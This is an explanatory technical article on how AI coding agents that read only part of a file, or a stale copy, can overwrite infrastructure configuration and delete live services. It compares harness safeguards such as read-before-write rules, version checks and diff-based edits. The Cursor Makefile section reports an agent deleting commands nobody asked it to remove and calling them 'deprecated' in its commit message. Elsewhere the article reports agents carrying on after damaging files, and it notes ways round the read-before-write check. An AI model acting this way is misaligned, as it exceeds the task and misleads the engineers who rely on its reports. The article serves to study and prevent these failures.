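# Partial file reading and destructive overwrites by AI agents editing infrastructure configuration

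## How an agent reads and writes files, and why a missing line in configuration can delete something

Infrastructure configuration is the set of text files that specify which programs a computer system runs, on how many machines, and with what memory, databases, network rules and permissions. Engineers used to edit these files by hand, but many now give the job to an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop, calling tools to read files, change them and run commands. If the agent reads only part of a file and then writes a new version of the whole file from that part, the settings it didn't read are lost. Many infrastructure systems soon delete from the running system whatever was removed from the file, so a request to change one number can end up deleting a database.

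### The loop of model, harness and tools

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which the model receives a description of each available tool and outputs structured requests to use them, and a separate program, the harness, carries out the requests.

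*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs through. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list a directory. The harness runs each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer.

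The model has no standing connection to the disk. It has only the file text that the harness pasted into the prompt, so if the harness pasted 2,000 lines of a 3,000-line file, the next step proceeds from those 2,000 lines. The context window also limits the prompt's length. It is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that a model can use in one call, and as Bolin notes, it has to hold the model's output as well as its input.

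### Why a read returns less than the file

Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a default context window of one million tokens for current Claude models. A configuration file of 36,000 tokens would fill less than 4% of that, so it is not obvious why a harness would cut the file short.

One reason not to read the whole file is quality, since the same page warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills. The other main reason is cost. Each turn of the loop sends the earlier conversation again, so a long file read near the start of a session goes back through the model on every later turn. Over a hundred turns, a 36,000-token file adds up to about 3.6 million tokens. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed and cached, but it isn't free, and the file still takes up space in the window. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* compares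 an unlimited tool response to searching an address book by reading every page from the top. It recommends paging, filtering, range selection or truncation for any tool whose output could be long, and gives 25,000 tokens as the default cap on tool responses in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

Other harnesses truncate files at different points. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent whose read tool returns 2,000 lines by default. If the text exceeds 30,000 characters, the tool keeps the first 10,000 and the last 10,000 and puts a marker between them.

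### Four ways to end up with part of the picture

The simplest kind of partial read is a truncated one, where a size limit cuts the text short. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined 600 published runs of coding agents built on two open-weight models and two harnesses. Only 0.92% of tool outputs contained truncation markers, but the runs were long, and 367 of the 600 had at least one. When the marker came with advice, such as a suggestion to narrow the search, 76.9% of the next actions narrowed the query, compared with 44.0% when it only announced the cut. A bare marker therefore seems to be a weak prompt to look for the missing text. However, there were only 50 bare markers, the outputs included searches and command results as well as files, and it is unclear from the runs whether the agents went on to recover the missing text correctly.

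An agent can also choose to read only a range of lines, such as 400 to 500. This is normal for coding agents, whose tools return small pieces by design. The median tool output in Kumar's sample was between 118 and 286 tokens. Sometimes the harness limits how much the agent can read. In *Read files in chunks of up to 250 lines*, an undated thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, a user posted an agent's quotation of its own tool description, which allowed 250 lines at a time and barred reading the entire file in most cases. Another user replied that task plans longer than this led to missed requirements, which is anecdotal but plausible. Sometimes a second model chooses the lines. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), a helper model receives the whole file and a query, and gives the main agent only the line ranges it selects as relevant.

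An agent can also delete a line after reading the whole file correctly, if the file changes before the agent writes to it. For example, if the agent reads the file at 10:00 and a colleague adds a firewall rule at 10:05, overwriting the file with text based on the earlier version would delete the new rule.

The last source is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with something shorter as it nears the limit of the window. Bolin describes Codex swapping the conversation for a smaller list of items once the token count passes a threshold. OpenDev works in stages. When the window is 80% full, it starts replacing old tool results with pointers about 15 tokens long, and at 99% a model summarises the middle of the conversation. OpenDev saves the full history to disk first, so the agent can look up details later. Bui reports that an early version which summarised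 everything lost file paths and variable names, and the agent then referred to files that did not exist. A summary that loses file paths is also unlikely to preserve a particular line of a long file, such as line 2,400.

### What a 3,000-line file loses

Take a configuration file of 3,000 lines at 12 tokens a line, or 36,000 tokens. A harness with a cap of 25,000 tokens returns

25,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 2,083 lines.

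Suppose the agent's task is to change one number on line 40, and it does so with a whole-file rewrite, a write that replaces all of the file's content with new text. The agent reproduces the 2,083 lines it has, with the one change, and the harness saves the result over the original. The new file lacks 917 lines, 31% of the old one. (The true loss would be slightly larger, since most read tools add line numbers and these use up tokens too.)

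The agent could instead make the same change from the same view with a diff-based edit, which specifies only the text to replace. The agent supplies the old and new versions of line 40, and the harness swaps them on disk. The 917 lines the agent still hasn't seen stay unchanged.

The other limits would omit more of this file. At roughly four characters per token, it is 144,000 characters long. If an agent requested the whole file, OpenDev's rule would leave about 208 lines from the top and 208 from the bottom, omitting about 2,580 in between. The result could look complete because it has a proper beginning and end. OpenDev's write tool would stop the agent from overwriting the file based on this view, because it rejects any path that already exists. Bui explains that accidental overwrites are "a common failure mode when agents reconstruct files from memory".

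Not every harness has such a block, and researchers still build tool sets that combine a truncated view with a full overwrite. The experimental agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) starts with an editor whose view command cuts a file off after 10,000 characters and whose edit command replaces the complete contents of an existing file. If the agent viewed the example file once and wrote back only what it saw, around 208 lines, or 7%, would remain. The agent could read the rest through its shell, and the paper reports no loss of this kind.

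### Why an omission can delete something

Losing 917 lines of a file can be much worse in infrastructure than elsewhere, because software acts on what the file says. Much modern infrastructure runs on declarative configuration, files that describe the state a system should be in. Software called a reconciler compares the declared state with the actual state and creates, changes or deletes things until they match. Some reconcilers run all the time, and others run when someone issues a command.

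Here is an invented file for a small online shop.

```
services:
  web:
    image: shop-web:4.2
    copies: 3
  payments:
    image: shop-payments:2.9
    copies: 2
  receipts:
    image: shop-receipts:1.7
    copies: 1
```

An engineer asks an agent to raise `web` from three copies to five. The agent reads the file only as far as the end of `payments`, then rewrites the file from what it read. The new version has `web` with five copies, `payments` with two, and nothing else. Its syntax is correct and it contains the change the engineer wanted. The reconciler starts two more copies of `web` and leaves `payments` alone. It then finds that a `receipts` service is running but is not declared in the file, so it removes the service.

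The reconciler has worked as designed. An engineer who wanted to retire `receipts` would have produced an identical file, so no one could tell from the file alone whether the deletion was intended.

When a service is no longer in the configuration file, some systems delete it, some delete it only if an option called pruning is on, and some leave it running. If only a single setting is missing, the system may fall back on a default value that stops a nightly backup or removes a memory limit while everything appears to run normally.

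Missing lines are easier to detect in ordinary program code. Suppose the agent drops the function `send_receipt` from the shop's checkout program, but other code still calls it. In a compiled language the program will not build, and in Python the first call raises an error, hopefully during a test. Harnesses use such errors to alert the agent. The one that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* runs a quick check after every edit to a Python file and gives the agent a list of syntax errors and undefined names. OpenDev queries a language server, a program that analyses source code as it changes, and attaches up to 20 errors to the result of the edit. Neither check would flag the two-service file, because a shorter list of services is still valid.

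The contrast has exceptions. A program can lose a function that nothing calls by name, such as a scheduled clean-up job, without producing an error. And many configuration tools report an error if a remaining entry refers to a deleted one. If `payments` had referred to `receipts`, the rewrite might have failed immediately.

### The four steps

The accident as a whole has four steps, and it takes all of them to do serious harm.

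1. **Incomplete view.** The agent holds only part of the file, or of the system the file describes, or holds an old version.
2. **Complete replacement.** It writes a full new version from that view.
3. **Application to the live system.** A reconciler, or a person running a deployment command, makes the running system match the new version.
4. **Late detection.** Nobody notices until someone needs what is gone.

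If a file with missing lines never reaches the live system, only a draft is damaged, and version control can usually restore it. If a service disappears but an alarm goes off within a minute, the loss is a nuisance. Late detection is probably the most variable of the four. In the public reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, most users noticed immediately, but in 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

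No public account of a major outage traces all four steps from a truncated read to a deleted resource. Each published incident or experiment documents one or two steps, sometimes three, and the others are inferred. The evidence that the agent saw only part of the file is usually the weakest, because the text in its context window at the time is rarely available publicly.

### Lost updates, and what a version check misses

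The problem of stale copies is much older than AI agents. Database and web engineers call it a lost update when a writer working from an old copy overwrites someone else's change. *Editing the Web* (Nielsen and LaLiberte, 1999), a note from the web standards body W3C, gives the standard example. Ron and Shirley both download document X and start editing. Ron saves first. When Shirley saves, her version overwrites Ron's edits, which she never saw.

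One remedy is a lock, which lets only one person edit at a time. Nielsen and LaLiberte point out that people forget to release locks, administrators break them and connections drop, so a lock still needs a backup. They propose checking, at the moment of writing, that the version the writer read is still current. The server labels each version of the document with an identifier, the ETag. Shirley's program sends that identifier back with her changes in an If-Match header, which tells the server to save them only if the version is unchanged. Because Ron has saved in the meantime, the identifiers differ and the server refuses. Shirley can then fetch the new version and merge her work into it, or knowingly overwrite Ron's edits. The programming interface guidelines for OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, describe the same exchange.

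Some agent harnesses also check whether a file has changed since the agent last read it. Fan and colleagues' harness stores a hash of the file's content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, and rejects an edit if the hash no longer matches. OpenDev compares the file's modification time with the time of the agent's last read. Either check would catch the firewall rule added at five past ten, provided the agent uses the editing tools. Fan and colleagues' harness does not track changes that an agent makes through shell commands.

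But a version check only establishes that nobody has changed the file since the agent read it. In the 3,000-line example, the agent's copy comes from the current version, so the check passes and the write deletes 917 lines. Catching this error requires checking whether the agent read the whole file. Fan and colleagues' harness does this by blocking overwrites of an existing file unless the read started at line 1 and its line limit covered the entire file.

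Compaction can remove a file's text from an agent's context window without causing either test to fail. The same harness keeps its record that the agent has read the file for the whole session, but the text may not last that long. In the paper's most complete set-up, the harness starts replacing bulky older tool output with short stubs once the conversation fills 60% of the usable window. The agent can fetch the original with a recall tool, but in 36 of the 64 configurations tested with that tool under varying window sizes and strategies, no model called it. Some models may have read the file again instead, which the stub also suggests. An agent that does neither still has permission to overwrite the file, because it did read every line and the version is current, even though the text is no longer in its window.

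## How Claude Code checks that a file has been read before it is overwritten

Anthropic's Claude Code also records which files the agent has read, and uses this record to enforce a read-before-write rule. In the rule's strict form, a write to an existing file fails unless the agent has read the file first. Anthropic relaxed the rule for its newer models in the summer of 2026, and its documentation is detailed enough to work out which overwrites the current version would stop. The rule concerns the first two steps of the accident, in which the agent sees only part of a file and then replaces all of it. The documentation describes the rule but doesn't report incidents, so any losses inferred from it are only possibilities.

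### What one read returns

Claude Code's Read tool takes a file path and returns the text with line numbers. Anthropic caps one call at 25,000 tokens by default. If the agent asks for a whole file that is over the cap, it gets the first page and a PARTIAL view notice, which shows how much of the file it received and how to fetch more with `offset` and `limit`, two parameters that select a range of lines. If the file is larger than 256 KB, the agent gets no text, only an error with advice to read a portion or search for what it needs. A request for a range over the token cap also produces an error.

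The 3,000-line example file, at 36,000 tokens and about 144 KB, falls between the two limits, so the agent would receive roughly the first 2,083 lines and the notice. At four characters per token, the same happens to files between about 100 KB and 256 KB. Larger files produce an error, which is arguably safer because the agent receives nothing it could mistake for the whole file. The notice only works if the model acts on it, but it includes advice, which seemed to make a difference in Kumar's sample.

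In its changelog for 9 October, Anthropic (2026) lists a new Read setting, `allow_large`, which lets the agent fetch a long text file in one call. With this setting, Claude Code compares the file's size with the space left in the context window rather than with the default limits. The example file fits in a window of one million tokens unless the conversation has nearly filled it. But the agent has to choose to use the setting. Anthropic's example is a user who asks for the entire file, and an engineer who wants one number changed is unlikely to ask for that.

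### Which models have to read before they write

Claude Code's Write tool rewrites whole files. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must read an existing file in the current conversation before they overwrite it, or the write fails with an error. According to Anthropic, newer models can overwrite a file they have never read if the Read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't need a permission prompt. Every model must still read a Jupyter notebook, or a file it has seen only with a PARTIAL view notice, before overwriting it.

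New files are exempt because they have no existing contents to lose. An agent can therefore get around the rule by deleting a file and creating it again. Anthropic mentions this workaround for files in old text encodings that the Write tool won't change.

The condition about permission prompts exempts many files, because Claude Code asks before reading outside the working directory, normally the project folder, but usually not inside it. So if an engineer starts a newer model in the folder that holds a company's infrastructure files, it can overwrite any of them without reading them first. The strict rule probably covers few sessions by now. Anthropic replaced its default Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models between 22 September and 9 November 2026, and all four replacements are newer than the models on the strict list.

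A newer model can therefore overwrite a file it hasn't read at all, but not one it has read two thirds of. Anthropic doesn't explain this counterintuitive difference, but a plausible reason is that an agent that writes a complete new file without opening the old one probably means to replace it, whereas an agent that has read 2,083 of 3,000 lines may believe it is reproducing the whole file with one change. On every model, the rule still blocks a write straight after a truncated read, which is the mistake in the 3,000-line example.

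The check seems to have two gaps. First, reading a file over 256 KB produces an error instead of a partial view, so the file appears to count as unread. A newer model could then overwrite it based on a summary from a subagent (a second model run with its own context window that passes only its final answer to the main agent). Second, Anthropic doesn't specify what kind of read lifts the block after a PARTIAL view notice. One `allow_large` call surely does, and fetching the last 917 lines with `offset` presumably does too. But a range that fits under the cap comes back without a notice, so a request for lines 1 to 50 might also lift the block. Fan and colleagues' stricter rule avoids this ambiguity.

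### How the rule loosened

In spring 2026 the rule was still strict and applied to small edits as well as whole-file writes. The blogger finisky explains in *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* that the Edit tool, which replaces one exact piece of text with another, refused to edit any file if it had no record that the file had been read.

Anthropic then relaxed the check in steps. In May, according to Claude News' *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026), the shell commands `head` and `tail`, which print the first or last lines of a file, began to count as reading it. In the first week of June, Anthropic added `grep`, which prints the lines that match a pattern. Anthropic's *Tools reference* says that version 2.1.208 allowed newer models to edit files they hadn't read, and that version 2.1.228 did the same for whole-file writes. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.208 Major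 Updates*, dates the first of these versions to 13 July. Version 2.1.228 came out by mid-August, since Anthropic's *whats new* (2026) lists version 2.1.234 for the week of 17 August.

The blog VibeCodeHQ explains the June change as a way to avoid redundant reads when an agent searches for a function and then edits it. Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for letting newer models overwrite files they haven't read. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* (2026) reports that the June release also added a restriction, a confirmation prompt before the agent writes to shell startup files or build tool configuration.

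### Files that change after the read

The July version also changed what happens if someone else alters a file between the agent's read and its edit. Before then, Claude Code refused the edit if anything in the file had changed, as an ETag check does. According to finisky, it first compared the file's modification time with the time of the last read. If the file was newer and the agent had read all of it, Claude Code then compared the contents, so that a cloud sync or antivirus program that changed only the modification time didn't block the edit.

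Claude Code now makes the edit if the text the agent wants to replace still appears exactly and unambiguously in the file, and if Claude Code can read the file without a prompt. Anthropic argues that this is safe because Claude Code matches the text against the file's current content. The edit result also includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that the agent can reread it before an edit that depends on the surrounding text.

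Suppose a colleague adds a firewall rule five minutes after the agent reads the file, and the agent then raises `web` from three copies to five. A standard version check would make the agent reread the file first. Claude Code makes the edit without a reread, and the firewall rule survives because the edit doesn't touch it. This protects against a lost update just as well and saves the agent a step.

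Matching the old text is a weaker check when two changes in different places depend on each other. If the colleague had instead moved the shop to a smaller machine with room for only three copies, the line about `web` would still match, so the edit to five copies would go through and the agent would learn of the move only afterwards. A version check would have made the agent look at the colleague's change before editing.

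This matching can't help with a whole-file rewrite, which has no old text to match. Anthropic describes how Claude Code handles changed files for edits, but not for the Write tool. If the agent never read the file, there is no earlier version to compare with the current one.

### A few lines can count as a read

An agent can satisfy the rule with the Read tool or by viewing the file with one of eleven shell commands, including `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `grep`. The shell command must run on a single file, without pipes or redirects, and must print at least some of the file's text.

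This is reasonable for an edit. If `grep` has shown the agent line 40, the agent has seen the text it wants to replace, and the harness leaves the rest of the file alone. But Anthropic applies the same list to the Write tool, which replaces the whole file. As the rule is worded, an agent could print the first 20 lines of the example file with `head` and then be allowed to replace all 3,000, even on an older model. Claude News states that partial reads with `head` and `tail` count for edits. The claim about whole-file writes is inferred from the documentation, which makes no exception for partial output, and could be tested on a scratch file in a few minutes.

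The same problem is less obvious with `cat`, which prints the whole file. According to Anthropic, when a successful command prints more than about 30,000 characters, Claude Code gives the agent only a short preview from the start of the output and the path of a saved copy. Running `cat` on the 144,000-character example file would therefore show the agent only a small part of it, but this too appears to count as viewing the file. Piping the output of `cat` into `head` doesn't count, although it prints the same lines as `head` alone. The check seems to depend on the form of the command rather than on how much of the file the agent receives.

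| What the agent has seen of an existing file | Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, through Read | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Nothing | Write fails | Write goes through if a read would need no prompt |
| The first page, with a PARTIAL view notice | Write fails | Write fails |
| A few lines, through `head` or `grep` | Write probably goes through | Write probably goes through |

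Under the same wording, a single `grep` might even lift the block that follows a PARTIAL view notice, which would make the third row less secure than it looks.

### A returned text is not a remembered one

Even a strict rule guarantees only that the harness returned the file's text at some point in the conversation. The model may still have missed line 2,400, or may copy it incorrectly into a new version an hour later.

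The text may also have left the context window by then. In October Anthropic added idle compaction, which summarises a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens if the user leaves it idle for about 54 minutes. The read-before-write rule applies to the current conversation, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether a read from before the summary still counts. If it does, Claude Code has the same weakness as Fan and colleagues' harness.

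A change on 3 November makes it easier to recover from this. Until then, if the agent reread an unchanged file, Claude Code could return a short message that the file was unchanged since the last read. This saved tokens while the earlier text was still in the context window, but left the agent without the text if compaction had removed it. Claude Code now returns the content again.

### Other harnesses, and the difference between a check and advice

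Crush is an open-source coding agent for the terminal, originally called OpenCode. In an early version of its code, opencode's *write.go*, the program compares the time the file was last modified with the time the agent last read it, and blocks the write if the file was modified after that read. This presumably also catches files the agent never read, since they have no read time to compare. But like any version check, it would allow the faulty rewrite of the example file.

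The program then shows the user the difference between the old and new text and asks for approval. The mistake would be easy to see here, because an edit meant to change one number would show 917 other lines being deleted. Claude Code also asks before a write, but only in manual mode. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, where a classifier decides most such requests.

Another flaw in *write.go* is that it checks the modification time before asking for approval but not afterwards. If a colleague saves a change before the user answers, the write deletes that change. The If-Match header avoids this problem because the server checks the version as it saves.

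In a later version of Crush, the description of the write tool, *write.md*, includes instructions to "Read the file first to avoid conflicts" and to use the editing tools for small changes. The model can ignore these instructions. The description also lists the check for changes since the last read, which is the part that the early code enforces.

Documentation often doesn't distinguish between what an agent normally does and what its tools enforce. *CoCo CLI agent tools*, from the data company Snowflake, says that its agent, CoCo, uses the Read tool to understand existing code before making changes. This description leaves open whether anything stops CoCo from writing to a file it hasn't read.

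A Claude model that must follow this rule in one product may run without it in another. Anthropic offers a file-editing tool to developers who build their own agents. Anthropic's *text editor tool* shows an exchange in which the model asks to view a file, and the developer's own program, the harness, reads it and returns the contents. The developer presumably has to make the harness refuse to overwrite a file that the model hasn't read.

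### Whether Anthropic should have relaxed the rule

The case for relaxing it is strongest for small edits. The changelog lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Reading the example file costs about 14 cents, and carrying it through another hundred turns adds 72 cents. Finding line 40 with `grep` costs a small fraction of a cent. The harness compares the old text with the file anyway, so skipping the full read saves money and time at little risk.

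Skipping the read saves proportionally less when the agent writes a whole file. The agent has to output all 36,000 tokens, which costs 72 cents. Reading the old version first adds a fifth to that, plus the cost of keeping a second copy in context for the rest of the session. There are still reasons to skip the read. Under the strict rule, a write to an unread file fails only after the model has composed the whole file, so the agent has to read the old version and then produce the new one again. And some files, such as a report that a script regenerates every night, aren't worth reading before the agent replaces them.

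The remaining argument is that models have improved. finisky notes that the model almost always reads a file before editing it. If so, the check rarely blocks an edit, which means it catches few mistakes but also causes very little disruption. Anthropic's line between older and newer models implies that it trusts the newer ones to decide when a read is unnecessary, but its documentation gives no figures for how often they are wrong.

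The argument against relaxing the rule is that a model's judgement sometimes fails, while a check in the harness works the same way on every call. A model may confuse a file with a similar one or write from an outdated memory of it. In infrastructure configuration, the result can be a valid file that soon takes effect on the live system. A read costs 14 cents, so the cost of one deleted database would cover a very large number of reads. The relaxed rule therefore seems reasonable for edits but hard to justify for whole-file writes to configuration.

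A team that wants the strict rule can probably restore it for its own files. Newer models are allowed to skip the read only if it wouldn't need a permission prompt, so setting Claude Code to ask before it reads the infrastructure folder should bring the requirement back, though it would also mean more prompts.

The other option is a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call. A hook can refuse whole-file writes to existing files in that folder and still allow edits. A permission rule for the folder can't, because the same path rule applies to both writes and edits. If a hook crashes or times out, Claude Code lets the call through, unless the team uses a setting added on 8 October 2026 that blocks it.

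## Two failures in Cursor and what editing by diff prevents

A read-before-write rule controls when an agent may replace a whole file. A diff-based edit changes only the specified parts of a file, so anything the agent hasn't read should survive. In one bug report on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, an agent rewrote a Makefile and dropped most of its commands, which a diff-based edit might have prevented. In another, the agent did make a diff-based edit, but the editing tool deleted a third of the file.

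According to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), Cursor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept its agent harness.

### A Makefile loses most of its commands

A Makefile gives short names, called targets, to longer commands, so an engineer can type `make deploy` instead of a series of Git commands. In the forum thread *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, a user describes a commit of 15 June 2026 in which an agent cut a project's Makefile from about 110 lines to about 31. The agent was adding commands for database migrations, which change a database's structure. The new file contained those commands, some related network commands and a help target, but it no longer had the targets for building, testing and deploying the program, or for starting and stopping a local Redis database.

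The commit message described this as removing "deprecated commands". The user had not asked for any removals, and the old targets were still in use. People had to run the underlying commands themselves until someone restored the old targets by hand and merged in the new ones.

The thread clearly documents a complete replacement. According to the thread, the deletion was caught late because the commit touched about 62 files, most of them for unrelated features, which made it easy to miss in review. But nothing disappeared from a live system, because a Makefile only stores commands for people to run and no reconciler acts on it. If the file had been declarative configuration, the same commit could have removed Redis itself instead of the shortcut for starting it.

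It is unknown whether the agent had read the old Makefile. A truncated read is unlikely, because 110 lines is less than half of even the 250-line limit that another Cursor user quoted. The word "deprecated" might mean that the agent saw the old targets and judged them obsolete. But an agent can look at the diff when it writes a commit message, so it may have noticed the deleted lines only then and made up a reason for the deletion.

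A Cursor employee asked the user to switch off privacy mode, recreate the problem and send the request ID so the company could investigate. The user declined, saying Cursor shouldn't create extra work for people who report bugs. Even a successful reproduction would have shown a new session, not the original one. The user also wasn't sure whether Opus 4.8 or Composer 2.5 had made the change.

Agents overreach like this often enough that *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in code editors, lists "Large Risky Edits" as a type of agent failure. These are sweeping rewrites where the task needed a small, precise change.

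### One change written in four ways

Take the invented shop file again, where an agent has to raise `web` from three copies to five but hasn't read the entry for `receipts`. In a whole-file rewrite, it outputs this:

```
services:
  web:
    image: shop-web:4.2
    copies: 5
  payments:
    image: shop-payments:2.9
    copies: 2
```

The `receipts` service is gone, and the write itself rarely produces an error.

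An agent that has read the whole file can still lose text this way if it abbreviates. Models sometimes write a comment such as `# other services unchanged` instead of repeating text. That comment is legal in YAML, the shop file's format, so the harness would save a valid file without those services. *Xcode Intelligence Chat Agent Changes Overwrite Entire File*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, reports a similar failure. The chat agent in Apple's code editor, running a local Qwen 3.6 model, often overwrote an entire source file with only its proposed change. An Apple engineer replied that the built-in agent hadn't changed and recommended newer agents with better tools.

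Exact string replacement needs only the text that changes:

```
old text:  copies: 3
new text:  copies: 5
```

`receipts` survives, but the edit fails if the old text is missing from the file or occurs more than once. *CODESTRUCT* (2026), a study of editing tools for agents, attributes most of these failures to those two causes. It traces many of the missing matches to differences in whitespace or formatting.

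Repeated text is probably a bigger problem in configuration than in program code, because one service's block looks much like the next. If `receipts` also had three copies, the harness would reject the edit above, protecting a service the agent hasn't seen. The agent would then have to include the line with the image name to make the match unique. But some tools have an option to replace every match, and using it here would raise `receipts` to five copies as well.

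To delete text by exact replacement, an agent has to supply that text, whereas an agent rewriting a file can delete text just by leaving it out. An agent that had never read the old Makefile targets couldn't have removed them by exact replacement, but one that had read them and wrongly thought them deprecated could have. Diff-based editing therefore prevents deletions of text the agent hasn't read, but does little to prevent deletions caused by bad judgement. Nobody knows which happened to the Makefile, so it's uncertain whether a diff would have prevented the deletion.

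A unified diff is the format that version control tools use to display changes:

```
@@ -2,4 +2,4 @@
   web:
     image: shop-web:4.2
-    copies: 3
+    copies: 5
   payments:
```

The header gives the position, four lines starting at line 2. A minus marks a line to remove, a plus marks a line to add, and the other lines are context. Text outside the diff stays the same if the change lands in the right place. A strict tool compares the context with the file and rejects the diff if they differ. A tool that applies the diff by line number alone can damage lines the agent didn't intend to change. If the diff had no context and its position was off by three lines, it would give `payments` five copies and leave `web` at three, and the file would still be valid.

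A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, seems to have run into this kind of error. In *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, manteins reports asking to replace lines 264 to 275 of a long Japanese document. The edit was applied around line 98 instead and deleted a different section. The user counted 12 errors that crashed sessions, plus one edit that damaged the file but returned success. Google's staff could not reproduce the problem.

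The fourth method uses a second model. The agent writes a sketch of the change, and the other model merges it into the file:

```
services:
  web:
    copies: 5
  # ... rest of the file unchanged ...
```

*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, _can1357, 2026) describes how Cursor trained a 70-billion-parameter model for this job. Lines that the agent never saw survive only if this second model receives them and copies them correctly. The second model may therefore rewrite the whole file, although it sees more of the file than the agent did, and a dropped line produces no error. The sketch is also dangerous if it goes to an ordinary write tool, which would save those four lines as the complete file.

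*SWE-Edit* uses one helper model to select lines for the main agent and another to carry out edits described in plain language. The editing helper receives the whole file and normally answers with search-and-replace blocks, but if it leaves the search part empty, the harness rewrites the entire file. OpenCode, an open-source agent separate from the one now called Crush, has a safer convention. In the version of its tool description in *AT-AT* (2026), a study of automatic tool improvement, the old text may be empty only if the file doesn't exist yet, so a field left blank by accident can't wipe out an existing file.

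Most agents that offer diff-based edits can still rewrite whole files. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of 13 open-source agents, found the same exact-replacement interface in five of them and notes that Gemini CLI and Cline have whole-file write tools as well as search-and-replace tools. Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, is an exception. Its write tool, like OpenDev's, can only create new files, according to *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven harnesses (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026).

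### What agents do when an edit fails

A refused edit leaves the file intact, so the danger is what the agent tries next. Refusals are fairly common. In *SWE-Edit*'s baseline runs on 500 programming tasks, 6.6% of GPT-5's edits failed because of formatting errors. For three other models, tested on 100 of the tasks, the rate was between 18% and 24%.

When an edit fails because the old text does not match the file, the best response is to read the file again. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real sessions with agents, describes a GPT-5.5 run in which this happened. The agent reread the file, found the actual code, made the change and passed all seven tests. Other agents on the same task tried to repair a truncated or partially read file and lost core functions. Infrastructure files face a similar risk, although the file in this task contained program code.

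Other agents try again after a failed edit. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) identifies runs of consecutive failed edits to the same file as a recurring pattern and finds that weaker models had more editing failures than stronger ones.

Some harnesses steer the agent towards rewriting the whole file. Barbaste and colleagues report that Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, switches to its whole-file write tool after three failed matches. If one edit in five failed and failures were independent, three in a row would occur in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. They would probably be more common than that, because an agent that misremembers a passage once is likely to misremember it again. An agent that has failed three times also has a poor grasp of the file's contents, so it is poorly placed to rewrite the whole file.

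An agent can also use the shell to edit files. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) examined 136 runs in which the open-source agent Pi changed an existing Python file. In 128 of them, the editing tool returned an error for a file that the agent eventually changed, nearly always because the model had put a string where the tool expected a structured object. In one run, the agent made three failed edits before running two commands with `sed`, a program that changes text by pattern. These runs are a subset of a larger experiment, so the failure rate may not be typical of Pi.

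A harness can also accept near matches. OpenCode and Hermes try a series of looser comparisons if the exact text isn't there, and Gemini CLI uses a model to repair the failed edit. This could go wrong in configuration files, where the closest match may belong to another service. The benefit may also be small. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin added a tolerance for differences in whitespace and Unicode characters to a harness and recorded 114 successful and 20 failed edits. The tolerance was never used. In about 11 of the failures, the model had invented the text to be replaced, and in about eight it had mixed line numbers into that text. If that pattern is typical, most failed matches occur because the model has the file's contents wrong, and the harness should reject those edits.

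### Experiments that compare the methods

In 2023, the open-source coding agent Aider switched from search-and-replace blocks to unified diffs for GPT-4 models, which often replaced code with placeholder comments. Bölük reports that one model's score rose from 26% to 59% with the change. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because later experiments with newer models favour search and replace.

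*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 real edits in five programming languages. Each model was given the old and new versions of the code and asked for a diff that turned the old into the new, so the test measured skill at writing the format separately from skill at programming. Claude 4 Sonnet's search-and-replace edits produced exactly the right code 94% of the time, compared with 82% for its unified diffs. GPT-4.1 scored 95% and 81%. The small GPT-4.1 nano did better with unified diffs, scoring 50% with them and 7% with search-and-replace. The paper's explanation for the stronger models' results is that each replacement is independent of the others, while a unified diff has headers and line counts that must agree with the rest of the patch.

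In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model to write edits in different formats. They then measured how often the edited code passed its tests and averaged the rates over five sets of results.

| How the model wrote the edit | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Complete new code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff, placed by line number | 33.2% |
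| The same, with numbered lines in the input | 37.7% |
| Diff placed by matching text, with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Whole changed functions, placed by matching text | 57.3% |

The patch tool in this experiment relied on the line numbers and skipped the usual check against the file. Nearly every numbered diff therefore applied without an error, but a program that checks code for mistakes later found extensive damage. This supports the worry about misplaced edits and suggests that the share of edits that apply is a poor measure of safety.

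Complete rewrites did well here under favorable conditions. The model had all of the code in its prompt, and the average input was only 318 tokens even in the benchmark with the longest code. The 3,000-line example file is over a hundred times longer. On inputs of more than 300 tokens in that benchmark, rewriting functions was as accurate as complete rewrites and used 16% fewer output tokens. Training the model to choose between the two formats increased the reduction to 26%.

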